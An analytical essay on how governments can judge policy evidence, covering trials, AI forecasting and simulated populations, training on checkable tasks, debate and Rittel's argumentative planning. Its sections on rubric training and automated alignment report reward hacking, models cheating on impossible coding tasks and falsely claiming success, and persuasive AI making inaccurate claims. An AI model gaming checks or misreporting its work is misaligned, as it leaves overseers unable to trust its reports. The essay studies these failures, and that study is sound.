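A trial still raises the moral problem of irreversible acts, because a child who spends a year with a bad experimental curriculum can't get that year back. But a trial limits the number of children who lose a year. A government that introduces the same curriculum everywhere without a trial is also experimenting on pupils, but without a comparison group to learn from.

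The more serious limit is that a policy may change when a government extends it from a few places to everyone. Class sizes are the standard example. In 1985 Tennessee began an experiment that eventually involved about 11,600 pupils between kindergarten and third grade. Each of the 79 schools that started it assigned pupils and teachers at random to small classes of 13 to 17 or to ordinary classes of 22 to 25. Pupils in the small classes scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 would lift a pupil from the exact middle to above roughly 58 per cent of the others.)

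In 1996 California offered its schools extra money to cut classes in the early grades from nearly 30 pupils to 20 or fewer. Nearly every district joined within a few years, so the programme covered well over a million children and cost more than a billion dollars a year. Schools needed tens of thousands more teachers, and the share of teachers in these grades who lacked full credentials rose from about 2 per cent to more than 12 per cent in two years. The evaluators found only small gains in test scores, and they could not be sure that smaller classes had caused them, because so few schools had kept large classes for comparison. Later research suggested that smaller classes did help, but that in some schools with mostly Black pupils a fall in the quality of teaching cancelled part or all of the benefit.

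Tennessee's experiment tested small classes with teachers who were already available, and it was too small to affect the supply of qualified teachers. California's programme was large enough to exhaust that supply, so in practice it combined smaller classes with less qualified teachers, which nobody had tested. The two states also started from different class sizes, so the Tennessee result would have been an uncertain guide even if California had had enough qualified teachers.

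Rittel and Webber had made a related point against incrementalism, the doctrine that governments should improve things in small steps. "Marginal improvement does not guarantee overall improvement", they wrote. They had in mind cases such as an office that computerises its paperwork and becomes harder to reorganise. They add that people tend to see problems below their own level, so a police chief asked what is wrong with the police will probably demand better hardware. California shows another way small improvements can fail to add up. Any single school could have improved by hiring one more good teacher, but the schools could not all do so in the same year.

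The effects can still be known to some extent. Before California's programme began, an official could have compared the number of new classrooms with the number of qualified applicants, and a state that wants smaller classes today can phase them in one grade at a time. California's attempt was one-shot in that it could not be repeated with the same children, but people learned from it.

Researchers can measure how well results carry over in general. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, the economist Eva Vivalt (2026) used 635 evaluations of development programmes that she had collected for earlier work. She grouped results that concerned the same kind of programme and the same outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment. In each of 47 groups, she left out one paper at a time and predicted its result from the others. Half of these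 predictions were within 0.093 standard deviations of the actual result. The average error was nearly twice as large, at 0.170, because a minority of the predictions missed badly. Calling such programmes "essentially unique" seems too strong, although predictions based on earlier trials can sometimes be far off.

### Language models that predict trials

Trials take years and many governments never run them. An AI system that could predict a trial's result might supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers have tried two methods. One is to ask a language model to play many imaginary participants, some of whom receive the treatment, and then compare the groups. The other is to show the model the plan of a trial and ask it to predict the result.

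Early attempts gave mixed results. *The AI interviewer*, which reviews some of this work, reports that a team using GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a reminder letter might work on older taxpayers but not on younger ones. A government needs to predict interactions like this to know where a policy will work. Another team reported about 78 per cent accuracy over 276 field experiments. Scores on published experiments are hard to interpret, though, because the model's training data may have included the results.

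In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) further trained a model on the answers of 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Its predictions then matched the spread of human answers in studies it had not seen 26 per cent better than before. This suggests that at least some of what people do in one experiment carries over to others.

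The largest test of simulated participants appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says Ashwini Ashokkumar and her colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 real participants. The predicted and actual effects were strongly correlated, so the predictions often showed which of several messages would work better. But the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, human forecasters exaggerate in the same way, and the model was much less accurate on 15 large studies that included field experiments. This is a serious weakness for policy, because a government usually wants to know what people will do, not how they will answer a survey.

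Simulated people can also give realistic answers and still be a poor guide to a policy's effects. Suppose 60 per cent of real people support a carbon tax before reading a leaflet and 62 per cent afterwards. A simulation that estimates 57 and 66 per cent is within four points both times, but it shows a gain of nine points when the real gain was two.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small language models predicted individual answers nearly as well as simple statistical methods fitted to human data. But their estimates of the messages' average effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with at most 4.4 for the statistical methods. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of how similar people had answered, the models'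 answers became more realistic, but the estimated effects got worse in eight cases out of nine. The models also overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 or higher among the people that one of the models simulated. These models were well behind the best ones of 2026, so the size of the errors may be out of date, but the arithmetic of the leaflet example still holds.

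Vivalt's study is a better guide to current models, partly because of how she dealt with leaked results. She collected plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose findings first became public in 2026, and tested each model only on findings that came out after its knowledge cutoff. Two language models, one of them also a forecaster, prepared the questions from the plans alone. The forecasting models had no internet access and had to state an expected effect and a range. This left 1,459 questions from 36 papers, of which 862, from 21 papers, were recent enough for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

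| Prediction | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, from the study plan | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other 2026 papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Earlier trials of the same programme (the older collection) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

Errors are in standard deviations, and the mean squared error gives extra weight to large misses. The last row comes from different studies, so it can't be compared fairly with the others, as Vivalt says. The median error is small partly because many of the effects were small. Someone with no information who predicted no effect every time would have had a mean squared error of 0.040, and the model's was a little over half of that. Part of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could predict.

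These are good results, and the models also gave some indication of when they were likely to be wrong. They gave ranges meant to contain the reported result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of the six models, between 75 and 83 per cent of the ranges did. Errors tended to be larger when a model gave a wider range. However, the newest models were only slightly more accurate than those released some months earlier, and the table does not compare the models with human experts who answered the same questions.

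The sample also favours what is easy to predict. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions and kept about a tenth, dropping most of the others because the published papers contained no matching number. The studies had unusually detailed plans, and models tended to do better when the plan was longer. One question was how new minimum order values in an online shop would affect the chance that a visitor buys something. Two of the studies dealt with bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, which are closer to what governments argue about but still very different from a freeway or a national tax reform.

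Even a model that predicted trials perfectly would give a government only the trials' results, which may not hold at full scale. In 1985 such a model would have predicted a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations from small classes in Tennessee, and California would still have run out of qualified teachers when it cut class sizes statewide. A separate forecast of the effects at full scale would help, but researchers have far fewer results against which to check such forecasts.

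Such predictions are therefore best used to decide which trials to run. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes simulating many options, picking out the most promising and then testing those on people, but warns that the ranking will be coarser than it looks. Vivalt suggests running trials where the forecasts are uncertain and where the answer could change a decision. Under either approach the trials have to continue, because only they can show whether the forecasts are still good. Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich quoted in taz, fears that without them researchers will feed simulated results into the next generation of simulations.

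### Simulated populations

Some researchers go beyond single trials and simulate a whole population, so that officials can try out a policy on it. The simulated residents would have to resemble the real ones, and Pew Research Center has tested how well they do. According to its *Methodology* (2026), Pew built a "digital twin" for each of several thousand Americans who had taken its surveys. It gave a language model the person's characteristics and asked it the questions that the person had answered. Pew titled its report "Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really".

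The models' failures were hard to predict. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which simulated answers from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 came within five percentage points of a real survey from January 2026. The two models succeeded on partly different questions. Someone who has only the simulated answers cannot tell which to believe. Gupta's *Science News* article *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026) reports on another study, which similarly found that digital twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they copy.

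Most researchers respond by trying to make the simulations more accurate. In *Human-Simulation Interaction*, a paper for a workshop on policy simulation, Chen (2026) argues that officials should also stop using simulations to predict. Chen's example to follow is an older kind of simulation, in which each agent follows a simple rule. The economist Thomas Schelling used one to study why neighbourhoods become segregated. He gave his agents only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves, and strongly segregated neighbourhoods appeared anyway. This showed that strong prejudice was not necessary for segregation, though it did not predict the future of any city. Anybody could change the rule and see when the pattern disappeared.

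When language models play the agents, they can deal with situations that nobody knows how to write rules for. But the user can no longer see the rule behind an agent's choice. As with a chatbot, the official describes a policy, reads what the simulated residents do and judges whether it sounds right. Chen thinks this leads people to trust the simulation to predict the future. Chen argues that predictive accuracy is the one test that a simulation of a wicked problem cannot pass, so making it more accurate will not give officials a good reason to trust it. Chen recommends that they instead run it many times under different assumptions and study where the results differ.

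Chen goes too far in treating policy results as unknowable by definition. Chalfin and colleagues estimated one such result, and Vivalt's models predicted many others from the study plans, mostly with small errors. Exploring with a model also depends on the model's accuracy more than Chen suggests. If simulated residents react twice as strongly as real ones, an official who varies the assumptions will find tipping points that do not exist. Chen accepts that reliable models are still necessary and that exploring can also produce false confidence, but offers no experiment showing that officials who explore make better decisions.

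The advice is still good for questions that nobody can test with a trial. Suppose a city simulates a new limit on rents a hundred times. In most runs few tenants have to leave, but in twenty runs many do, and in all twenty the landlords have turned flats into holiday lets. The city learns to ask how many landlords could legally make that switch, which the planning office can look up. It can't conclude that a fifth of all possible futures are bad, because the hundred runs are not a sample of futures.

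## Whether success on checkable questions justifies trust on the others

A city can check an AI system's forecast of bus passenger numbers against ticket counts a year later, and the system may be right year after year. The city has no such test for the same system's advice on where to build a freeway. Whether accurate bus forecasts are a reason to trust the freeway advice depends on how alike the two tasks are, and on whether the system's training could have made it good at one and bad at the other.

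### The case for extending trust

Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for estimation and decision analysis, argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025) that AI systems can do high-level strategic thinking and that people underrate this possibility. His examples include questions about which systems of government do most for economic development and how to divide resources among causes. He points out that the commentators and forecasters his readers trust most work mainly from public information, which an AI system can read too.

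A common objection is that AI is improving only at tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematics and programming. Gooen replies that programming is only partly verifiable. A test can show that a program works, but not that its code is simple, well documented or easy for others to maintain, and AI systems have been getting better at writing such code too. This is a fair point, although experienced programmers largely agree on what bad code looks like, while commuters and residents have no similar agreement about a bad freeway. Bad code also usually causes trouble within months.

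He also thinks people can partly assess strategic work. The stronger tests he lists include forecasting, playing strategy games such as Civilization V, and predicting what particular experts would conclude after deliberation. The weaker ones include checking an argument's facts and consistency, comparing the answers of larger and smaller models, and requiring a detailed justification for any surprising claim.

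Some of these tests are more useful for policy than others. Civilization V has fixed rules and a way to win, so it is a tame problem, however long a game takes. Predicting experts' conclusions measures agreement with experts, who on Rittel and Webber's account have no special standing to decide how many homes it is acceptable to lose for a faster commute. Forecasting is the most informative test because a forecast can be right whether or not anyone approves of it.

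Gooen's last point is that human experts are hard to verify too. A council that hires a transport consultant can't confirm her recommendation, so it relies on her record and on how well she answers questions. It seems inconsistent to accept this from a person and reject it from a machine with a better record. This argument is persuasive for any single piece of advice. But if a hundred councils ask one AI model, they may all get the same mistake, whereas a hundred consultants would make many different mistakes. Gooen presents his essay as a collection of thoughts and leaves most of the hard data for later, and some of those data now exist.

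### Forecasting records

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still beat AI models, and projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027. But in July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and two others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

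Whether AI systems now forecast as well as people is still disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench keeps comparing newer models with human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment works with human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that professionals still lead each individual bot on Metaculus's leaderboard. It cautions against relying on claims of parity based on questions already resolved, because the answers may have leaked into what the models read. A forecaster who works with an AI company, writing in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), compares the tournament wins to exhibition matches, but thinks AI systems are now close to human performance, mainly because they can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

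The best AI systems are therefore very good forecasters, whether or not they are better than the best people. For a council, it matters more which questions the systems are good at.

ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gives the forecaster the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared the forecasters' results with those prices. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had done worse than the price they were given. None had reliably done better, after a correction for running so many tests at once. A system can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the price, but councils will rarely have a market price for questions such as how much traffic an unbuilt road will carry.

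Policy questions also tend to be conditional, since an official wants to know what will happen *if* the city does something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The test is direct evidence that a good record on one type of question need not carry over to another, though the systems have changed considerably since then.

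Even a correct conditional forecast may not give the official the effect of building a new freeway. Cities that build one may have busier roads in 2040 merely because growing cities build more freeways, the same problem that arose with police hiring and crime. Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a free version of Civilization, to study whether AI systems can forecast the effect of a change. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to observe the effect directly. But skill at forecasting in Freeciv would still have to carry over to real cities.

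Long-range forecasts are also hard to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system put the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040 at 7 per cent. It gave sensible reasons, such as the number of viruses involved and the cost of refitting buildings to clean the air. Nobody can score the forecast for years, and even then one result will be little evidence of the system's skill. If a rival system had forecast 30 per cent and infections didn't halve, the first forecast would have given that outcome only about 1.3 times the probability that the second did (0.93 ÷ 0.70). Forecasters earn a reputation over hundreds of questions, and a one-shot project such as a freeway supplies very few.

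A forecaster with a strong overall record can also be weak in a particular field. Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. They usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works well only when the past is a good guide. The past is a poor guide to some of the policies that governments most want advice on, such as the response to a new technology or disease.

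These records are still useful. A council choosing between two systems for a traffic forecast should prefer the one with the better record on similar questions. That record is a reason to trust the forecast in the system's advice, though a weaker one as the question becomes more conditional and more distant.

### From mathematics to conversation

Training experiments can show more directly than a finished system's forecasting record whether training on checkable tasks improves other answers, because researchers control the training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model on about 5,000 prompts each, using the same method throughout and varying only the prompts and the source of the reward.

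Yin and colleagues trained some copies on competition mathematics with verifiable rewards. They trained others on open-ended chat requests, using scores from a reward model, a second AI model trained on human preferences to rate whole answers. They also trained copies on mathematics problems using the reward model's scores, then tested every copy on mathematics, programming and conversation.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
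|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The first two tests measure the percentage of correct answers. The conversation tests measure how often an AI judge preferred the copy's answer to another model's.

Training on mathematics with automatically checked answers clearly improved other skills. Programming improved by 24 points although the prompts contained almost no programming, and conversation improved too. But the gains in conversation were only about 45 per cent as large as those from training on conversation on AlpacaEval 2, and about 70 per cent as large on Arena-Hard. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts from many subjects, scored about the same in conversation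 as the model trained only on mathematics. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

So skill carries over in both directions, but the experiment used small models that answered without extended reasoning, and larger systems may behave differently. The starting model was also very poor at conversation, so some of its improvement may have come from simply learning to give an orderly reply.

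The bigger problem is that the conversation scores record which answer a judge prefers. An answer about the tax rate could win because it is clearer and more thorough, and still be wrong about what firms will do. The scores also depend heavily on who is judging. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with a different AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the mathematics-trained copy's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 29.9 to 8.9 and the chat-trained copy's from 61.2 to 21.9. The order stayed the same, which is reassuring.

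### Training with written criteria

Developers have looked for a way to grade answers that falls between an automatic check and a general impression. One method is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A second model marks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted total. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is the special case in which the rubric's only criterion is whether the answer is correct.

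Suppose a rubric for freeway advice gives 3 points for figures that match the city's records, 2 for stating how many households would lose their homes and 1 for admitting uncertainty. An answer that omits the number of households but meets the other criteria gets 4 out of 6, or 0.67. If the number of households were worth 6 points instead, the same answer would get 4 out of 10, or 0.4. The marking can be accurate in both cases, but someone has to choose the weights, and for a freeway that choice is a large part of the dispute.

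The results so far are mixed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that when a weak marker graded a model's answers to medical and scientific questions, the model's rewards rose during training but stronger markers did not confirm the gains. The weak marker gave credit, for example, for meeting half of a two-part criterion or for merely being on the right topic.

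Better markers greatly reduced this problem. But when the rubric left out important ways for an answer to fail, markers using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that better marking alone does not ensure that higher rubric scores mean better answers. A rubric for policy advice seems especially vulnerable to such omissions, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a plan might fail.

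Another method, in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025), turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions so that a program can check the choice. But if the question is which of two freeway plans is better, the answer key is only as good as the judgement of whoever wrote it.

### Errors that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give the strongest reasons against relying on success elsewhere. Their paper concerns alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A leading proposal is to have AI systems do more and more of this research. Bowkis and colleagues fear that this could produce a convincing but mistaken assessment that the next system is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research are not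 trying to sabotage it.

Their argument depends on the idea of a fuzzy task, which has no clear evaluation criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus even if they can't explain how they know. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the output is *systematically* flawed. One of their main examples is deciding what a large body of experiments implies about a future AI system.

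Training on human approval causes trouble on such tasks because it removes the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a batch of reports, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch nine-tenths of the obvious errors and one-tenth of the subtle ones, and training eliminates the ones they catch. The next batch has 26 errors, 8 obvious and 18 subtle. The reports are much better, but reviewers caught 74 per cent of the errors in the first batch and will catch only about 35 per cent in the second. If they judge quality by how many errors they find, they will become too confident.

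The example supports the claim that the remaining errors are harder to find. It doesn't show that AI research will contain more errors than human research, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest only that it might. Gooen could reply that human researchers also write for reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think training optimises AI output for approval more strongly.

They add that AI errors may be unlike human ones. An AI agent might build a test to see whether another model is scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a human reviewer might not look for it. AI systems may also produce arguments that people can't follow, and they may make the same errors as one another because they share training data and methods.

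Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training on a widening range of mostly verifiable tasks will solve the problem. Models already write well, but Bowkis and colleagues think this is because people can judge writing reliably enough to train models on it. They argue that if people cannot evaluate performance on a task, they cannot directly measure whether skill has carried over to it. Yin and colleagues' conversation scores illustrate this difficulty, since they measure only what a judge preferred.

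Good results on checkable tasks may not even show that a system did the task properly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. People caught these failures because the tasks were checkable, and a similar failure in a report on school reform would be harder to notice.

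### Which steps apply to policy advice

The argument about approval applies to policy almost unchanged. Annotators who read advice on a freeway can notice bad arithmetic and a missing paragraph on noise, so training should reduce both. They are less likely to notice that the traffic model ignores the drivers a new road attracts. Policy also raises a problem that the paper does not discuss, which is the annotators' own values. A model may learn to weigh the loss of homes against shorter commutes as the annotators do, and reviewers who share their values will see nothing to correct.

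The point about unfamiliar errors applies less fully to public questions. Opponents who know the neighbourhood will read a freeway plan, and one of them may notice that the proposed junction runs through a cemetery. Alignment research has fewer reviewers with this kind of independent knowledge. Arguments that nobody can follow are even less of a worry, because a council can refuse to act on them. It would lose some good advice that way, but it could leave the neighbourhood standing while it waited for a clearer argument.

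Mistakes are easier to correct in some policies than in others. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people cannot correct alignment research by trial and error, because a mistaken verdict could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. A city can easily reverse a bad bus timetable. A freeway is harder to undo and so closer to their case, although its failure would rarely be as catastrophic as the one they fear. They also note that science corrects itself well in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. Much of the evidence on policy is more like the evidence in psychology.

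Their paper also assumes a hidden fact, since the next AI system either is scheming or is not. That assumption fits a traffic forecast but may not fit a choice between values, which may have no single true answer.

### Convincing people and being right

If people could tell good advice from bad by discussing it, they would need to worry less about flawed approval. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems persuade, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

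The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write at the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching.

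The number of factual claims in a conversation seems to explain much of the difference. AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants were poor at detecting falsehood. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

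This is good evidence that an AI system can be convincing without being right. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not assign accuracy at random, and they checked the claims with an automated procedure. They also told the AI systems to persuade, while a council would normally ask for balanced advice. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a vote on a freeway may take place the same evening.

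Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so persuasiveness is a sign of neither accuracy nor error. A councillor who finds an AI system's case convincing has learned little about whether it is true.

### Five studies with one flaw

Agreement among several sources can also mislead. Suppose a council starts with even odds that a new motorway will shorten journeys, and an AI system finds five studies, each with a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the studies are independent, the council can multiply the five ratios (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243) to get odds of 243 to 1, or a probability of 99.6 per cent.

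Suppose all five studies used the same traffic model, and the model has a flaw that affects every study in the same way. Once the council has read the first study, the other four add nothing, because they were bound to agree with it. The odds therefore stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. No study overstated its result, so the error comes only from multiplying the odds together.

A council will rarely know for certain whether its studies share a flaw, but even a small chance that they do greatly weakens the evidence. Let each study favour the claim with probability 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes all five studies give the same result. The probability that all five favour the claim is then 0.9 × 0.75⁵ + 0.1 × 0.75 ≈ 0.289 if it is true, and 0.9 × 0.25⁵ + 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.026 if it is false. The odds are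 about 11 to 1.

| Chance that the five studies share the flaw | Odds in favour of the claim | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 70 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 10% | 11 to 1 | 91.8% |
| 100% | 3 to 1 | 75% |

Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten papers suggest that an AI system is safe but all assume the same theory of how such systems behave. The same problem arises when a council asks five chatbots about the motorway and all five say yes, because different companies' models were trained in similar ways on many of the same documents. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect the models' errors to be correlated, but they don't measure how strongly, so we don't know which row of the table applies to chatbots.

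The council would do better to look for evidence that, if wrong, would be wrong for a different reason, such as traffic counts from a city that built a similar road. This kind of evidence could become scarcer if most cities took the same advice from the same few models, because their choices would differ less. Researchers learned about police numbers because hundreds of cities had made different choices.

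### Checking the facts and the consistency

People who cannot test a recommendation directly can still test parts of it. The simplest check is to verify each of its factual premises. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will soon carry a checklist showing that several AI models have confirmed their factual accuracy and logical consistency. He compares these checks to programmers' tests and to the software that mathematicians use to verify proofs.

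Fact-checking catches invented sources, outdated laws and wrong figures, which may invalidate a recommendation that depends on them, but it does not catch omissions. Every sentence in a report on a freeway can be true even if the report never mentions the school beside the route. Checking facts with a second language model is also less reliable than checking a proof with software, because proof software applies fixed rules, while the second model may have learned the same falsehood as the first. A person with access to the original records can check the most important figures more reliably.

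Consistency checks need no outside information. An official can ask the same question in different words, or ask related questions whose answers constrain one another. Suppose a system recommends a rent limit in response to seven wordings of a question and opposes it in response to three. If the wordings are equivalent and the question has one right answer, at least three of the system's answers are wrong. The official can see that the recommendation is unreliable without knowing which answers are wrong.

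Asking a system related questions can reveal subtler faults. Suppose it gives a 30 per cent chance that a new tram line will carry more than 20,000 passengers a day, and a 40 per cent chance that it will carry more than 25,000. These can't both be right, since any day with more than 25,000 passengers also has more than 20,000. Or suppose it gives a tax rise a 50 per cent chance of passing, and puts the chance of a recession at 30 per cent if the rise passes, 10 per cent if it doesn't, and 35 per cent overall. The first three figures imply an overall chance of 20 per cent (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10), so at least one of the four is wrong.

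The same method works on value judgments. A system might support displacing 40 households to save the average commuter one minute in the east of a city, but oppose displacing 20 for the same saving in the west. No single rate for trading homes against time fits both answers. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as a lack of other housing in the west. But if the system can't give one, and the richer residents live in the west, the check has found a possible bias in their favor.

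Answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. A system that underestimates every construction cost by a third will give the same estimate however the question is worded, and its totals will add up. A system that always counts a lost home as worth nothing will also be consistent. Training that rewards consistency could make the problem worse, because a model could earn the reward by repeating its first mistake, which would make the mistake harder for officials to notice. Passing a consistency check is therefore much weaker evidence about a system than failing one.

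### Debate between models

Debate is a more ambitious proposal. It is part of scalable oversight, which is research on methods that help people judge AI outputs they could not judge unaided. Two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. If one makes a false claim, the other has an incentive to expose it. The debaters narrow the dispute to one step that the judge can evaluate, so she doesn't have to examine the whole case.

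In a debate over the freeway, one AI model might predict that the road will cut journeys by 10 minutes. The other replies that this estimate assumes no new drivers. The first predicts that there will be few, and the second cites counts from a similar road that attracted many. The judge can look up those counts, even though she couldn't audit the full traffic model. Debate can catch omissions, which ordinary fact-checking misses, as long as one debater can identify them and the judge can follow the point.

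Bowkis and colleagues think debate may be useful but doubt that existing versions can handle the tasks they worry about. Some parts of a hard question may still require judgement after it is broken up, such as how closely the other road resembles this one. Experts may disagree about these parts, and the judge may get them wrong. Combining the answers can also introduce errors, because debate was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows if every step is sound, whereas a policy case often combines several uncertain pieces of evidence. A judge who correctly rates each of the five motorway studies at 3 to 1 can still multiply them to reach 243 to 1 if neither debater mentions that the studies share a traffic model.

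Two copies of one model are particularly likely to leave such a flaw unmentioned, since they have the same gaps in what they learned. Using models from different companies should help somewhat. The persuasion study also gives a reason to limit the length of the speeches. Its participants heard only one side, so it did not test debate, but a judge facing 37 claims per side could easily be swayed by their number. Shorter speeches would at least give her time to check the claims that decide the matter.

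On questions of value, debaters can reveal the assumptions behind a recommendation. One might show that its opponent's plan would mean losing 40 homes for each minute saved, and the opponent might reply that the alternative leaves ambulances stuck in traffic. The judge will then understand the choice better, but she still has to pick a winner using her own view of how many homes a minute is worth.

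## Whether an AI should recommend a policy or help people argue about it

A judge who has heard two AI models debate a freeway must still decide how many lost homes a minute of saved travel time is worth. Rittel thought that every plan for a wicked problem rests on judgements like this, and that the people who will live with the plan should make them together and in the open. If he was right, an AI system might help a city more by organising the argument than by recommending a route. But even after a well-organised argument, the council still has to decide.

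### Planning as argument

Rittel explained his remedy, argumentative planning, in a 1971 lecture in Karlsruhe, printed as *On the Planning Crisis* (1972). The people concerned work out the problem and the solution together by criticising one another's proposals. They raise a question, take positions on it, collect arguments for and against each position, decide, and go on until the next question comes up. His example is a company choosing a site for a plant. Somebody may object that the company should first ask whether to build at all. If it decides to build, it compares three sites, picks the best, and then has to ask whether the building should have one storey or two.

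Rittel gave two reasons for including everyone affected in planning. The first is that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among many people, and those whom the plan will affect usually know the most. He called this a "symmetry of ignorance", meaning that nobody knows better just because they have a degree or a position. The second is that every step of a plan includes a premise about what ought to be, which he called a deontic premise, and professional training cannot justify it. People who see only the finished plan cannot tell which of these premises went into it.

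The first reason is overstated, and Rittel admitted in the lecture that he was exaggerating on purpose. Residents know which junction frightens their children, but they don't know how many homicides an extra police officer prevents. Researchers could estimate that only by comparing many cities. The second reason is better because it holds even if the planner knows every fact.

Rittel thought argument might help people understand one another, but he did not promise that it would produce agreement. He hoped that people who had to explain their judgements would forget less, become more doubtful and discover where they disagreed most. He also thought that anyone who lets another person plan for them should insist on seeing how that person does it. A council that lets an AI system plan for it has the same reason to insist on seeing how the system does it.

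He gave computers a small part in planning, which he described as alternating between producing options and eliminating them. Producing options is easy, he said, and "even a computer may be capable of helping there", but a computer cannot help eliminate them, because that takes judgement. He later dismissed the knowledge in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, as "freeze-dried prejudices". He wanted computers to work like his glasses, which helped him to see but did not see for him.

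### An issue map for one street

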